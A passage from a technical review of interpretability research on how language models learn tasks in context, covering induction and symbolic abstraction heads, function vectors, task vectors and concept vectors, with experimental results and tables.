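An adaptive head depends on earlier heads for information about the surrounding block. To find these earlier heads, Saanum and colleagues trained linear probes (simple classifiers) on each head's output to predict whether the current block was of the same type as the one before it. With simple blocks, the probes were more than 90 percent accurate for several heads. With the larger units, accuracy was lower and the heads that carried this information were in later layers. The researchers called the heads that carried this information context-matching heads.

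One of them, head 4 in layer 13 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, looks like an ordinary previous-token head. When the researchers ablated it, an induction head in layer 14 still attended mostly to successors but almost completely lost its preference for those from the correct block. If the ablated head only supplied the previous token, removing it should have stopped the induction heads in layer 14 from finding successors at all.

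A chain of previous-token heads can explain this. When a second such head, in a later layer, attends to the previous position, the vector there already includes information about the token before that. Each additional step adds more distant context. Another head in the same model gathers this context more directly, by attending to several preceding tokens at once. The circuit thus extends the one from the two-layer model by having induction heads match against a longer stretch of text.

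Ablating all heads whose probe accuracy exceeded 85 percent sharply worsened both the models' predictions and the accuracy of the induction heads' attention. Ablating random heads had a much smaller effect. The main results also held in four other models, from the Gemma, Llama, SmolLM and Qwen3 families.

The researchers also tested natural language prompts. One mentions the Alamo in San Antonio and the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco, then ends "After seeing the Alamo, I realized how much I liked San". An adaptive head in layer 19 of Qwen2.5-1.5B attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while a static head in layer 2 attended about equally to both. The pattern held on average over 32 such prompts.

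This evidence is weaker than the results on artificial sequences because it consists of attention patterns without an ablation. Some of the prompts also require more than matching context. In one, planet Fulty has less sunlight than planet Julty and the speaker likes the sun, so the model must infer which planet the speaker prefers. Other components could have made that inference and passed the result to the induction head.

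### Rules over arbitrary tokens

Matching a longer context does not help when the relevant tokens are new. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used prompts such as this:

iac ^ ilege ^ iac
ptest ^ yi ^ ptest
ks ^ ixe ^

The answer is "ks", because each line follows the rule ABA, in which the last item repeats the first. Other prompts use the rule ABB, in which the last item repeats the second. Llama-3.1 70B gets 95 percent of such prompts right when given two solved examples.

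Ordinary induction gives the wrong answer here. The current token is the caret, which has occurred five times before, followed by "ilege", "iac", "yi", "ptest" and "ixe". "ks" is the only token in the last line that never followed a caret. Matching two tokens doesn't help either, since "ixe" has not appeared before.

Yang and colleagues propose a circuit with three stages, which handles the prompt as follows.

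1. **Abstraction.** In early layers, symbol abstraction heads work at the last item of each solved example. At the second "iac", such a head finds the matching token in the same line and attends to it. It then copies that token's place in the line and not its identity. The vector at this position now represents "same as the first item", or A. At the second "ptest", the result is the same.
2. **Induction.** In middle layers, symbolic induction heads work at the final caret. They attend to the last items of the two solved examples, read A from both and predict that the next item will also be an A.
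3. **Retrieval.** In later layers, retrieval heads look for the item in the current line that has the role A. They attend to "ks" and copy it to the output.

The last stage is ordinary copying, but the model selects what to copy by its role. This is a form of indirection, as when a variable in a computer program points to a place in memory and the program fetches whatever value is stored there.

#### Separating roles from tokens

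To test the account, Yang and colleagues needed prompts in which the role of a token changes while the token stays the same. They paired the prompt above with an ABB prompt built from the same tokens:

ilege ^ iac ^ iac
yi ^ ptest ^ ptest
ixe ^ ks ^

The last items of the solved examples are still "iac" and "ptest", and the correct answer is still "ks", but these items now have the role B. If a head's output contains only token identities, patching it from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt should change nothing. If the output contains the role, the patched model should apply ABB to "ks ^ ixe ^" and answer "ixe", which is wrong for both original prompts.

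The researchers scored each patch by how far it moved the model towards that answer:

s = (logit of "ixe" − logit of "ks") after the patch − (logit of "ixe" − logit of "ks") before it

If "ks" leads by 4 before the patch and by 1 after it, the score is 3. In Llama-3.1 70B, these scores were high in early layers at the last items of the examples, and then in middle layers at the final caret, as expected for the first two stages. To locate retrieval heads, the researchers kept the rule fixed and swapped only the two tokens in the last line. Patching between those prompts had an effect in later layers.

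Ablation led to the same conclusion. The researchers removed heads from highest to lowest score, and the probability of the correct answer soon fell to zero. When they instead removed the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers, they had to remove almost all the heads in the model to get the same result.

The representations of A and B are not perfectly abstract, because the outputs of both the abstraction heads and the symbolic induction heads retain some information about which tokens are in the prompt. But part of the output generalises, since a classifier trained to tell ABA from ABB on one set of tokens was more than 98 percent accurate on entirely different tokens.

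"Symbolic induction" is also a loose name. An ordinary induction head matches on the preceding token, so a symbolic version might match on the preceding role. Yang and colleagues tested this with four-item rules such as AABA and ABCB, which distinguish matching on the preceding role from matching on position in the line. The heads matched mainly on position. They find the same position in earlier examples and copy the role that filled it.

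Symbolic induction heads differ from ordinary induction heads. Across the heads of Llama-3.1 70B, the symbolic induction score had a correlation of only 0.11 with the prefix-matching score, but 0.86 with each head's measured contribution to function vectors. Yang and colleagues conclude that symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads are essentially the same, and that a function vector for this task is the predicted role.

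The researchers looked for the circuit in 13 models. All the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models they tested had significant heads of each type and solved the task almost perfectly with ten examples. The older GPT-2 models did poorly on the task, and the researchers found no robust evidence of abstraction heads in them.

### What the examples contribute

Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, asked whether a model builds this circuit as it reads the examples or already has it and needs the examples only as input. Small models are useful for this question because they need several examples to do well. Gemma 2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter Google model, gets 17 percent of ABA prompts right with one example and 99 percent with ten.

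Mostly the same heads were involved regardless of the number of examples. Wessel ranked the heads for each stage with one, two, four and ten examples and counted those that stayed in the top five every time. In Gemma, these were three abstraction heads, four symbolic induction heads and three retrieval heads. In Llama 3.1-8B, the counts were three, four and four, respectively. Qwen 3-4B was less stable, with one, one and three, largely because its leading heads changed places with one another. In all three models, adding examples mainly changed the strength of the effect. For example, the score of Gemma's main symbolic induction head rose from 0.9 to 7.4 on ABB prompts.

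Wessel then ran Gemma on prompts with ten examples, saved the outputs of seven symbolic induction heads and nine retrieval heads, and patched them into prompts with no examples, such as "ks ^ ixe ^". Accuracy rose from 1 to 56 percent on ABA and from 8 to 73 percent on ABB. Gemma completed the same prompt with either its first or its second token, depending on which rule the saved outputs came from. Patching random heads had almost no effect.

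One objection is that the patch might simply insert the answer, since the prompts with ten examples ended in the same two tokens as the short prompt and retrieval heads output a specific token. Wessel replies that patching only the retrieval heads brought Gemma to 18 percent on ABA, far below 56 percent. This is convincing for Gemma on ABA but less so elsewhere. Retrieval heads alone brought Gemma to 43 percent on ABB, and they brought Llama to 48 percent on ABA, more than its symbolic induction heads did. Some of the improvement in those cases may well come from inserted answers.

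A cleaner experiment patched only the symbolic induction heads, using their outputs from a prompt with entirely different tokens. Those outputs can't contain the right answer, because it doesn't occur in that prompt. The table shows accuracy on ABA prompts with one example.

| Model | No patch | Patch from a prompt with the same tokens | Patch from a prompt with different tokens | Share of the gain that remains |
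|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 59.5% | 83.0% | 83.0% | 100% |
| Gemma 2-2B | 16.5% | 70.5% | 54.0% | 69% |
| Qwen 3-4B | 27.0% | 82.5% | 56.0% | 52% |

In Llama, the rule transferred fully between prompts that share no tokens. In Gemma and Qwen it transferred only partly, so their symbolic induction heads seem to also carry something specific to the tokens. When the prompt contained no examples, the rule again transferred fully in Llama, and Gemma kept 73 percent of the gain. Qwen kept about half on ABB, but on ABA the patch had too little effect for a useful comparison.

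#### Replacing the examples with a function vector

Wessel also tried to trigger the circuit with a function vector. For each rule, Wessel averaged the outputs of 29 heads over ten-example prompts that Gemma had answered correctly, and summed the averages into a single vector. Adding this vector to the residual stream in layer 12, at the last position of a prompt with no examples, raised accuracy on ABA from 1 to 86 percent.

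Wessel then disabled one stage of the circuit at a time.

| Condition, with no examples in the prompt | ABA | ABB |
|---|---|---|
| No function vector | 1% | 11% |
| Function vector | 86% | 88.5% |
| Function vector, symbolic induction heads ablated | 65% | 89% |
| Function vector, retrieval heads ablated | 13% | 28.5% |
| Random vector of the same length | 0% | 0.5% |

On ABB, the vector fully replaces the symbolic induction heads, so removing them makes no difference once the vector is present. On ABA, it replaces them only partially. The retrieval heads are necessary in both cases, because the vector specifies only the rule and a later component still has to find the token that fits. A function vector therefore works only if the model already has the components to apply it.

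Wessel multiplied the vector by 25 before adding it. At its natural size, it raised accuracy on ABA only to 2 percent, and at 100 times that size accuracy fell back to 21.5 percent. So the later stages can respond to a strong signal of this kind, but the signal is much larger than the one these heads normally produce together. The patching experiments don't have this weakness, since they use activations at their natural strength.

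### The limits of the symbolic circuit

The circuit passes the test of arbitrary content, and in Llama its middle stage also passes the transfer test. However, the task is very simple. The answer is always one of the two tokens in the last line, so the model only has to select which one to copy. Wessel compares the task to a three-column table with a copy operation, and leaves open whether the findings extend to richer forms of reasoning.

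Letter-string analogies cannot be solved by copying alone. In the pattern "a b c" to "a b d", the model has to replace the last letter with its successor. Yang and colleagues found the same three stages on this task, and also on analogies that use synonyms and antonyms. Wessel confirmed the three stages for letter strings in Gemma 2-2B, where the leading symbolic induction and retrieval heads were the same as for ABA and ABB but the leading abstraction heads were different. Wessel did not repeat the patching and function-vector experiments on letter strings, so the evidence that examples merely activate an existing circuit still comes from the copying task.

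Transformers can also follow such rules without the three-stage circuit. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers from scratch on ABA and ABB prompts with one example. The models developed abstraction heads, but not symbolic induction or retrieval heads. Instead, they kept the two tokens of the unfinished line in separate parts of the residual stream and rotated them, depending on the rule, so that the output layer would read the correct one. Even a network with no attention learned to represent the roles A and B separately from the tokens, although how it does so is unknown.

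The training data determined whether a model learned the rule or a shortcut. In one experiment, Li and Webb trained models on data in which half of the vocabulary appeared only as A and the other half only as B. Models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens did well on new prompts that kept these roles but failed when the roles were reversed, because they had learned which tokens go where instead of the rule. Models with a larger vocabulary passed the reversed test despite training on data with the same bias.

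## How function vectors are extracted and what they trigger

Wessel's vector for the ABA rule was the sum of several heads' average outputs on prompts that showed the rule. Todd, Li and colleagues introduced this way of representing a task in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) and applied it to more than 40 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or translating a word. The steps are easiest to follow for their antonym task, in which the model must give the opposite of a word.

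The researchers began with a cruder experiment on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They ran the model on many antonym prompts and averaged the residual stream at the last token after layer 12. They then added this average at the same place in prompts that contained a new word but no examples, and GPT-J gave the correct opposite 24.3 percent of the time. Since the average evidently encoded the task, they next looked for the attention heads that had produced this information.

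### Extracting the antonym vector

Each prompt has ten solved pairs, such as "hot: cold" and "tall: short", and ends with a query, such as "early:". Todd and colleagues ran GPT-J on 100 such prompts and recorded what every head wrote at the last token. For a head a and a task t with a set of prompts Pₜ, the average output is

āₜ = (1 / |Pₜ|) Σ a(p), where p runs over the prompts in Pₜ

The words differ from prompt to prompt, so averaging largely removes their effect and keeps what the prompts share. That includes the task, but also anything the head outputs at the end of every prompt with this layout.

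Next, they shuffled the outputs among the inputs, which gives pairs such as "hot: short", "tall: dark" and "light: cold". The examples no longer show a relationship, so GPT-J is less likely to complete "early:" with "late".

They then ran the model on a scrambled prompt p̃ while replacing one head's output with its antonym average. The head's effect is the gain in the probability of the correct answer y:

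effect(a, p̃) = P(y | p̃, with a replaced by āₜ) − P(y | p̃)

If the probability of "late" rises from 0.10 in the scrambled prompt to 0.15 after the replacement, the effect is 0.05. This is activation patching in the denoising direction, so a large effect does not show that the model would fail without the head.

They repeated this for all 448 heads on 25 scrambled prompts per task and averaged the effects over 18 tasks that GPT-J could learn from examples. The largest average effect was about 0.053. Ranking heads by this average favours those that contribute to many tasks. The same heads supply the vector for every task, and only their average outputs differ between tasks.

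The function vector is the sum of these averages over the selected set of heads, A:

vₜ = Σ āₜ, where the sum runs over the heads in A

For GPT-J, A contains the ten heads with the largest average effects, because adding more improved results little on most tasks. Todd and colleagues used 20 heads for Llama 2 7B, 50 each for Llama 2 13B and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, and 100 for Llama 2 70B. Each set is about 2 to 3 percent of the model's heads. On prompts with examples, GPT-J's ten heads attend mainly to the outputs of the solved pairs, such as "cold" and "short".

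The last step is to add the vector to the residual stream h at the final token of another prompt:

h′ = h + vₜ

Todd and colleagues added the vector about a third of the way through the model, at layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J. The selected heads are in different layers, but they all write to the same residual stream, so their average outputs can be added together at a single layer. Adding each head's average output at its own layer instead worked about equally well on most tasks. With the antonym vector added, GPT-J gave the correct opposite of a new word 48.2 percent of the time without any examples, about twice the rate of the cruder method.

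### Accuracy in other prompts

The table shows average accuracy on six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, capital cities, English-to-French translation, past tenses and plurals.

| Model | Scrambled examples | With function vector | No examples | With function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

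Todd and colleagues tested only queries that each model answered correctly when given ten proper examples. The figures therefore measure how much of the model's existing ability the vector recovers. Including the other queries made little difference to the results in GPT-J.

The vector works better with scrambled examples than with none, probably because a scrambled prompt still shows the layout and the kind of word to output. In a shuffled list of countries and capitals, every output is still a capital. On 34 further tasks, with no examples in the prompt, accuracy with the vector averaged 46.1 percent in GPT-J and 74.2 percent in Llama 2 70B. In GPT-J, the vector had little effect on giving synonyms, classifying sentiment, naming an athlete's sport or putting a word's first letter in lower case.

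Ordinary sentences are a harder test of transfer because they do not resemble the prompts that produced the vector. Todd and colleagues put a word into each of five sentences, added the antonym vector at every token that GPT-J generated, and checked whether the word's antonym appeared within five tokens. The antonym appeared in 46.0 to 67.7 percent of cases, depending on the sentence, compared with at most 2.7 percent without the vector. Even when the sentence was "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", GPT-J with the vector produced the antonym 52.7 percent of the time, for example "correct" for "erroneous".

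Other vectors also worked in ordinary sentences, though less consistently. The past-tense vector succeeded 67.2 percent of the time in one sentence and 16.1 percent in another. The French vector sometimes made GPT-J continue in French after translating the word, so it may represent something broader than translating one word. Adding the vector again at every token could also explain the continued French.

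### Patching a whole hidden state

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, independently developed a simpler method that does not select heads. They show the model a prompt such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →" and save the entire residual stream at the last arrow after some layer L. They call this saved state a task vector. Then they run the model on "Corn →" alone and replace the residual stream at the arrow after layer L with the task vector. If the vector represents the task, the model should answer "Yellow".

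The first prompt ends in a dummy query, "Plum", because the first L layers can process the query as well as the examples, so a state from a prompt that ended in "Corn" might already contain the answer. The second prompt has no examples because the remaining layers could otherwise learn the task from them directly. The experiment separates two stages, in which the early layers compute a task vector from the examples and the later layers apply it to a query.

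Hendel and colleagues tested 18 tasks on seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, choosing the best layer for each model on separate data. With the task vector, accuracy was about 80 to 90 percent of what the models achieved with the examples in the prompt. Without examples or a task vector, it was only 10 to 20 percent. On antonyms, LLaMA 13B scored 0.19 with neither, 0.74 with the task vector and 0.80 with the examples. The method did much worse in some cases, such as English-to-Spanish translation, where the smallest model scored 0.26 with the task vector and 0.76 with the examples.

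They also tested conflicting information by leaving examples of one task in the prompt while patching in the task vector of another. Given past-tense examples and the vector for the "-ing" form, the model produced the "-ing" form 95 percent of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, it followed the vector 77 and 78 percent of the time. The later layers therefore rely mainly on the state at the last token, even when they can still attend to the examples.

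*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) describes task vectors as an alternative account of how a model represents a task. A task vector overwrites the whole state, which requires no search for heads but cannot show which components supplied the task. A function vector comes from identified heads and is added to the existing state. When Todd and colleagues added an average of the whole state instead of a function vector, GPT-J's accuracy on the six tasks without examples was 9.5 percent, compared with 57.5 percent with the function vector. This did not test Hendel and colleagues' method, which replaces the state instead of adding to it.

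### Evidence that the vector is a trigger

A function vector for capital cities is the same whether the query is "Syria" or "South Africa", so it cannot determine the answer by itself. When Todd and colleagues added this vector to a prompt about Syria, the log-probability of "Damascus" rose by 4.9, making the word about 134 times as likely. For South Africa, the largest rise was for "Pret", the start of "Pretoria". Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector is a trigger that selects an operation, much as a name in a computer program refers to a function defined elsewhere. Later layers then carry out the operation using what the model learned in training. For the ABA and ABB rules, Wessel's ablations showed that the retrieval heads are among the later components that do this.

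Todd and colleagues offer three arguments against the alternative view that the vector acts directly on the output. Such a vector might move every word's representation by the same fixed amount, or raise the scores of all words of a suitable kind.

A function vector's effect usually peaks when it is added in the early or middle layers and falls sharply about two thirds of the way through the model. If the vector acted directly on the output, it should also work when added late, because whatever a component adds to the residual stream remains there until the last layer. Some nonlinear computation between the layer where the vector is added and the output must therefore be necessary. The pattern is less clear for tasks such as picking an item from a list, where the effect in GPT-J varied little between layers.

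The antonym task supplies another argument. If adding a fixed vector v turned "big" into "small", adding it again would have to turn "small" back into "big":

big + v = small and small + v = big, so 2v = 0

The vector would have to be zero, so the two words would be identical. The same reasoning applies to the days of the week, which return to the start after seven steps. Yet with a vector for "next item", GPT-J correctly gave "Monday" after "Sunday" and "a" after "z".

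This rules out a fixed shift but not every linear rule. If "big" is +1 and "small" is −1 along some direction, multiplying by −1 could turn each into the other. Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, found directions along which a linear rule fits the data. They modeled the answer's position along each direction as a weighted sum of the positions of the query word and the separator, plus a constant. On antonyms in GPT-J, the three best fits explained an average of 97 percent of the variance, compared with 1 percent after the researchers shuffled the answers. The fit was poor in early layers and better in later ones.

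Early layers might therefore transform the words until a simple linear rule works. However, the separator's vector in a later layer may already include the model's predicted answer, in which case a good linear fit would not show how the model computed that answer. Either way, the model must first transform the query, which is compatible with the trigger account.

#### Likely output words

The logit lens applies a model's output layer to an internal vector to show which words the vector promotes. Todd and colleagues used it on function vectors and found that the capital-city vector promotes "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", and the plural vector promotes plural nouns. The antonym vector promotes words related to opposition, such as "counterpart", "negate" and "destroy", but the French vector produces nonsense.

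To test whether these words explain the effect, they constructed new vectors that gave the same probabilities under the logit lens, either for the top 100 words or for all 50,000 or so tokens in the vocabulary. The table shows GPT-J's accuracy without examples.

| Task | Function vector | Matches top 100 words | Matches all words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalisation | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
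| Capital cities | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Past tense | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Plurals | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

Matching the top 100 words recovered almost none of the effect on antonyms, so the vector contains more than a list of likely outputs. On capital cities it recovered most of the effect, so promoting the right kind of word probably contributes there. The last column is harder to interpret because GPT-J's vectors have only 4,096 numbers, and matching about 50,000 word scores leaves little freedom in the vector's direction. A reconstruction might work because it closely resembles the original vector rather than because the word scores matter.

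Later evidence also shows that a function vector can work without decoding to meaningful words. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested 12 tasks, with eight prompt templates each, on six models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Its function vectors were differences between average activations, so they differ somewhat from Todd and colleagues' sums. Some raised accuracy above 90 percent even though the logit lens decoded them to incoherent words. Function vectors also worked in cases where the logit lens could not decode the correct answer at any intermediate layer.

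Model families may differ in how they get from a function vector to an answer. Adding a vector greatly changed the logit lens output in Mistral's intermediate layers but barely changed it in Llama's and Gemma's, although the vectors worked equally well in all three. These results support the claim that a function vector is more than a set of word scores.

### Adding vectors to combine tasks

If function vectors represent operations, adding and subtracting them might produce new operations. Todd and colleagues tested this on lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They extracted vectors for copying the first item ("Italy"), copying the last item ("France") and giving the capital of the first item ("Rome"). They then combined them to get the capital of the last item ("Paris"):

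last capital = last copy + first capital − first copy

Subtracting "first copy" from "first capital" should leave the difference between naming a capital and copying a word. Adding "last copy" should then apply this operation to the last item in the list. The table compares the combined vector with one extracted directly from examples of the new task, this time on all queries.

| Operation on the last item | GPT-J, ten examples | GPT-J, extracted vector | GPT-J, combined vector | Llama 2 70B, extracted vector | Llama 2 70B, combined vector |
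|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Capitalise | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Capital city | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| English to French | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Past tense | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Plural | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Capitalised first letter | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Product to company | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

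The best result is for capital cities in GPT-J, where the combined vector scored 0.60 and ten actual examples scored only 0.32. But with the vector, GPT-J mostly failed on antonyms, French, past tenses and plurals. It was able to do past tenses and plurals, since it scored about 0.9 on both when it saw examples.

In Llama 2 70B, the combined vector did at least as well as the extracted one on every task. Where it failed, as on French, the extracted vector failed too, although the model scored 0.84 with ten examples. A single vector, however it is obtained, does not seem to capture such a task well. In Llama 2 13B, however, using the combined vector instead of the extracted one lowered the score on capital cities from 0.73 to 0.37.

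In all these combinations, one part selects a word from the list and the other transforms it. Todd and colleagues suggest that addition may work because separate mechanisms perform the two parts. The results do not show that the model can combine any two operations this way, such as two transformations in a row.

### What each example contributes

A function vector averages over many prompts, which hides how the examples in a single prompt add up to a task. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, calculated a separate vector for each prompt and then for each example within it. To isolate one example, they blocked attention so that the last token could read only that example and the query. They then tried to rebuild the vector of the whole prompt, v, from the vectors of its n examples:

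v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

The weights w₁ to wₙ were the same for every prompt in a batch, so they could not adapt to individual prompts. In Gemma 2-2B, the rebuilt vector still pointed in nearly the same direction as the real one, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925, where 1 means an identical direction. Adding it to a prompt without examples also recovered most of the real vector's effect. The examples therefore contribute almost independently to the vector, although later layers may still combine it with the query nonlinearly.

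The weights depend on how informative an example is. The pair "put: put" fits both the past tense and simple copying, while "go: went" fits only the past tense. Wang and colleagues built prompts in which about two thirds of the examples were ambiguous and measured how the function-vector heads distributed their attention. In one past-tense experiment, the three unambiguous examples out of ten received 32 percent of the heads' attention to examples when the researchers blocked attention between examples, and 61 percent in the intact model.

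Reading earlier examples could improve the vector in two ways: by changing where the heads attend, through the queries and keys, or by changing what they copy, through the values. Wang and colleagues separated the two by taking queries and keys from either the intact or the blocked model, and values from either one, which gives four combinations. Let F(i, j) be the accuracy of the resulting vector, where i is 1 if the queries and keys come from the intact model, j is 1 if the values do, and 0 means the blocked model. The contribution of the queries and keys is their average effect with each kind of value:

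φ = ½ [F(1, 0) − F(0, 0)] + ½ [F(1, 1) − F(0, 1)]

If the accuracies were F(0, 0) = 0.40, F(1, 0) = 0.60, F(0, 1) = 0.45 and F(1, 1) = 0.70, the queries and keys would contribute 0.225 of the total gain of 0.30, and the values would contribute 0.075. In the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, the queries and keys usually contributed more than the values, and their contribution was more consistently positive. Changes to the values sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it.

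This differs from a common theoretical account, in which a model gives more weight to examples that resemble the query. Replacing the query in ambiguous prompts mainly reduced the total attention to examples, whereas replacing the examples changed which ones the heads preferred. The exception was prompts about capitalisation, where the query mattered more. All the tasks were simple mappings between words, so it is unknown whether examples of multi-step reasoning also add up this way.

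Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, reached a related idea from theory. They conjecture that a task vector works like a single solved example made by blending the originals. In a simplified transformer without softmax, they showed that training can produce a state containing a blended input x* = Σ βᵢxᵢ and a blended output y* = Σ βᵢyᵢ, where the β are weights. Adding this state to a prompt with a new query x gives a prediction proportional to

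y* (x* · x)

The query changes only the prediction's size and sign. The prediction always lies along y*, so one vector cannot represent a mapping whose outputs lie in many directions. Dong and colleagues designed one-to-one mappings that no rule of this form can solve, and confirmed that task vectors failed on them in real language models. But the formula cannot describe everything a vector does in such models, because the capital-city vector produces a different capital for each country. According to the trigger account, the later layers produce these different outputs using what the model learned in training.

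### Choosing heads without a causal search

Todd and colleagues' search must test every head on many scrambled prompts. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* tries a method that needs less compute because it runs the model only once per prompt and uses no scrambled examples. For each head, the researchers take the average output at the final colon of the task prompts and subtract the output they would expect after a colon, given the head's average behaviour in general text. They select the heads with the largest difference.

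The method also yields a different vector, the sum of the differences, which should exclude anything a head writes after every colon regardless of the task. In Gemma 2-2B, the researchers tested both ways of selecting ten heads with both ways of constructing the vector. The table shows accuracy on 120 new queries without examples.

| Task | Causal search, average outputs | Causal search, differences | Largest difference, average outputs | Largest difference, differences |
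|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Capital city | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Past tense | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Country to language | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Country to currency | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| English to French | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Neither way of selecting heads is consistently better. The one that takes less compute does well on antonyms and past tenses but fails completely on capitals and currencies. For heads from the causal search, using differences worked at least as well as using average outputs on every task, and often much better, so average outputs probably do contain material that interferes with the task. For the other heads, using differences didn't help.

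The two methods shared only two or three of their ten heads in Gemma, and the one that needs less compute chose heads in earlier layers. Different sets of heads can therefore yield working vectors for the same task, so triggering a task does not identify a unique set of heads responsible for it. In GPT-J, the two selections shared four to seven heads and performed equally well. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) found almost no overlap between the heads that represent a concept most consistently across prompt formats and those that a causal search selects.

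In GPT-2 small, a much weaker model, the vector of differences conveyed only what kind of answer to give. With the vector for capital cities, the model named a capital on all 120 queries but almost never the right one, and it favoured capitals from the prompts that had produced the vector. When the researchers decoded the vector into words with the J-lens, a different method from the logit lens, other capitals also ranked highly.

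## Where function vectors stop generalizing

Most of the function vectors described so far came from prompts that list a few solved word pairs. A prompt can also pose the same task as a multiple-choice question or a written instruction. The vector should stay much the same across these forms if it represents the task itself, but change if it represents something narrower, such as "giving opposites in a list of word pairs".

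### Open-ended and multiple-choice prompts

*Causality ≠ Invariance* compares function vectors for seven concepts: antonyms, synonyms, categories, causes and effects, translation, past tenses and plurals. Each concept appears in three formats: open-ended examples in English, open-ended examples in French or Spanish, and English multiple choice, where each word comes with four lettered options and the model must give the right letter. The researchers ran 50 prompts for each concept in each format on four models, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen2.5 7B and 72B. They selected the function-vector heads by their causal effect across all three formats.

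In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors for the same concept had a cosine similarity close to zero between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Vectors for different concepts had an average similarity of 0.90 when they came from the same type of prompt. A vector's direction therefore depends mostly on the prompt's format. The vectors still grouped by format when the multiple-choice prompts asked for the word itself instead of a letter, so the need to answer with a letter doesn't explain the grouping.

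Nearly orthogonal vectors can still share a small component. Suppose a function vector is the sum of a format part, with 90 percent of its squared length, and a concept part, with the other 10 percent, and that all the different parts are orthogonal to one another. Two vectors for different concepts in the same format would then have a cosine similarity of 0.90, while two for the same concept in different formats would have a similarity of only 0.10, even though their concept parts were identical.

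Patching between formats suggests that some information carries over. The researchers took a head's average output from intact prompts in one format and patched it into scrambled prompts in another. For the most effective head, patching from multiple-choice prompts into open-ended English ones raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23. In the opposite direction, the largest rise was 0.02, perhaps because the patch also overwrites information that the model needs to choose a letter.

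### Concept vectors

The researchers then looked for heads that represent a concept the same way in every prompt format. They used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. For each head, they calculated the cosine similarity between its outputs on every pair of prompts. A head's score is the rank correlation between these similarities and a list with a 1 for every pair that shares a concept and a 0 for every other pair, so it is higher when prompts with the same concept produce more similar outputs than other prompts do.

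For example, four prompts might consist of one open-ended and one multiple-choice prompt for each of two concepts, antonyms and plurals. These form six pairs, and in two of them both prompts have the same concept. The head scores 0.83, the maximum possible for these six pairs, if those two pairs have the highest similarities, and −0.83 if they have the lowest.

Summing the outputs of the highest-scoring heads gives a concept vector. These vectors grouped mainly by concept, but those from the same type of prompt had an average similarity of 0.55, which suggests that they retain some information about the format.

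Concept vectors and function vectors come mostly from different heads. In all four models, the top five heads for one kind of vector included none of the top five for the other. The two top-20 sets shared four heads in Qwen2.5 7B and at most one in each of the other models. The separation is less complete in larger sets. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two top-100 sets shared 28 heads, compared with about 10 expected by chance.

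#### Steering with each kind of vector

To compare what the vectors do, the researchers used prompts with conflicting examples. One prompt contains three pairs of antonyms, then two English words with their French translations, and ends with "salty". Llama 3.1 70B normally continues with the translation, assigning a probability of 49 percent to "sa", the start of "salé", and only 2 percent to "sweet". The researchers added antonym vectors from each format, multiplied by 10, and recorded which token gained the most probability.

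| Prompts that produced the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open-ended, French | "su", +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice, English | opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

With the function vector from French prompts, the model produced "su", the start of "sucré" ("sweet"), so it was giving the opposite in French. The vector from multiple-choice prompts mainly promoted the bracket that comes before a lettered answer. Function vectors from Spanish prompts pushed the larger models towards French almost as strongly as those from French prompts did, so they seem to carry a general signal to answer in a foreign language.

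Concept vectors were more consistent than function vectors, and the prompt determined the output language. When the prompt contained Spanish antonyms instead of English ones, a concept vector from English prompts steered the model towards the Spanish antonym.

Concept vectors have almost no effect on a prompt without examples. They can strengthen a concept the prompt already contains, but only function vectors can introduce one. Function vectors also have larger effects when the format stays the same. The researchers suggest that concept heads might detect a relation that function-vector heads then apply, or that they might be a backup circuit, but they did not test either.

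### Instructions and examples

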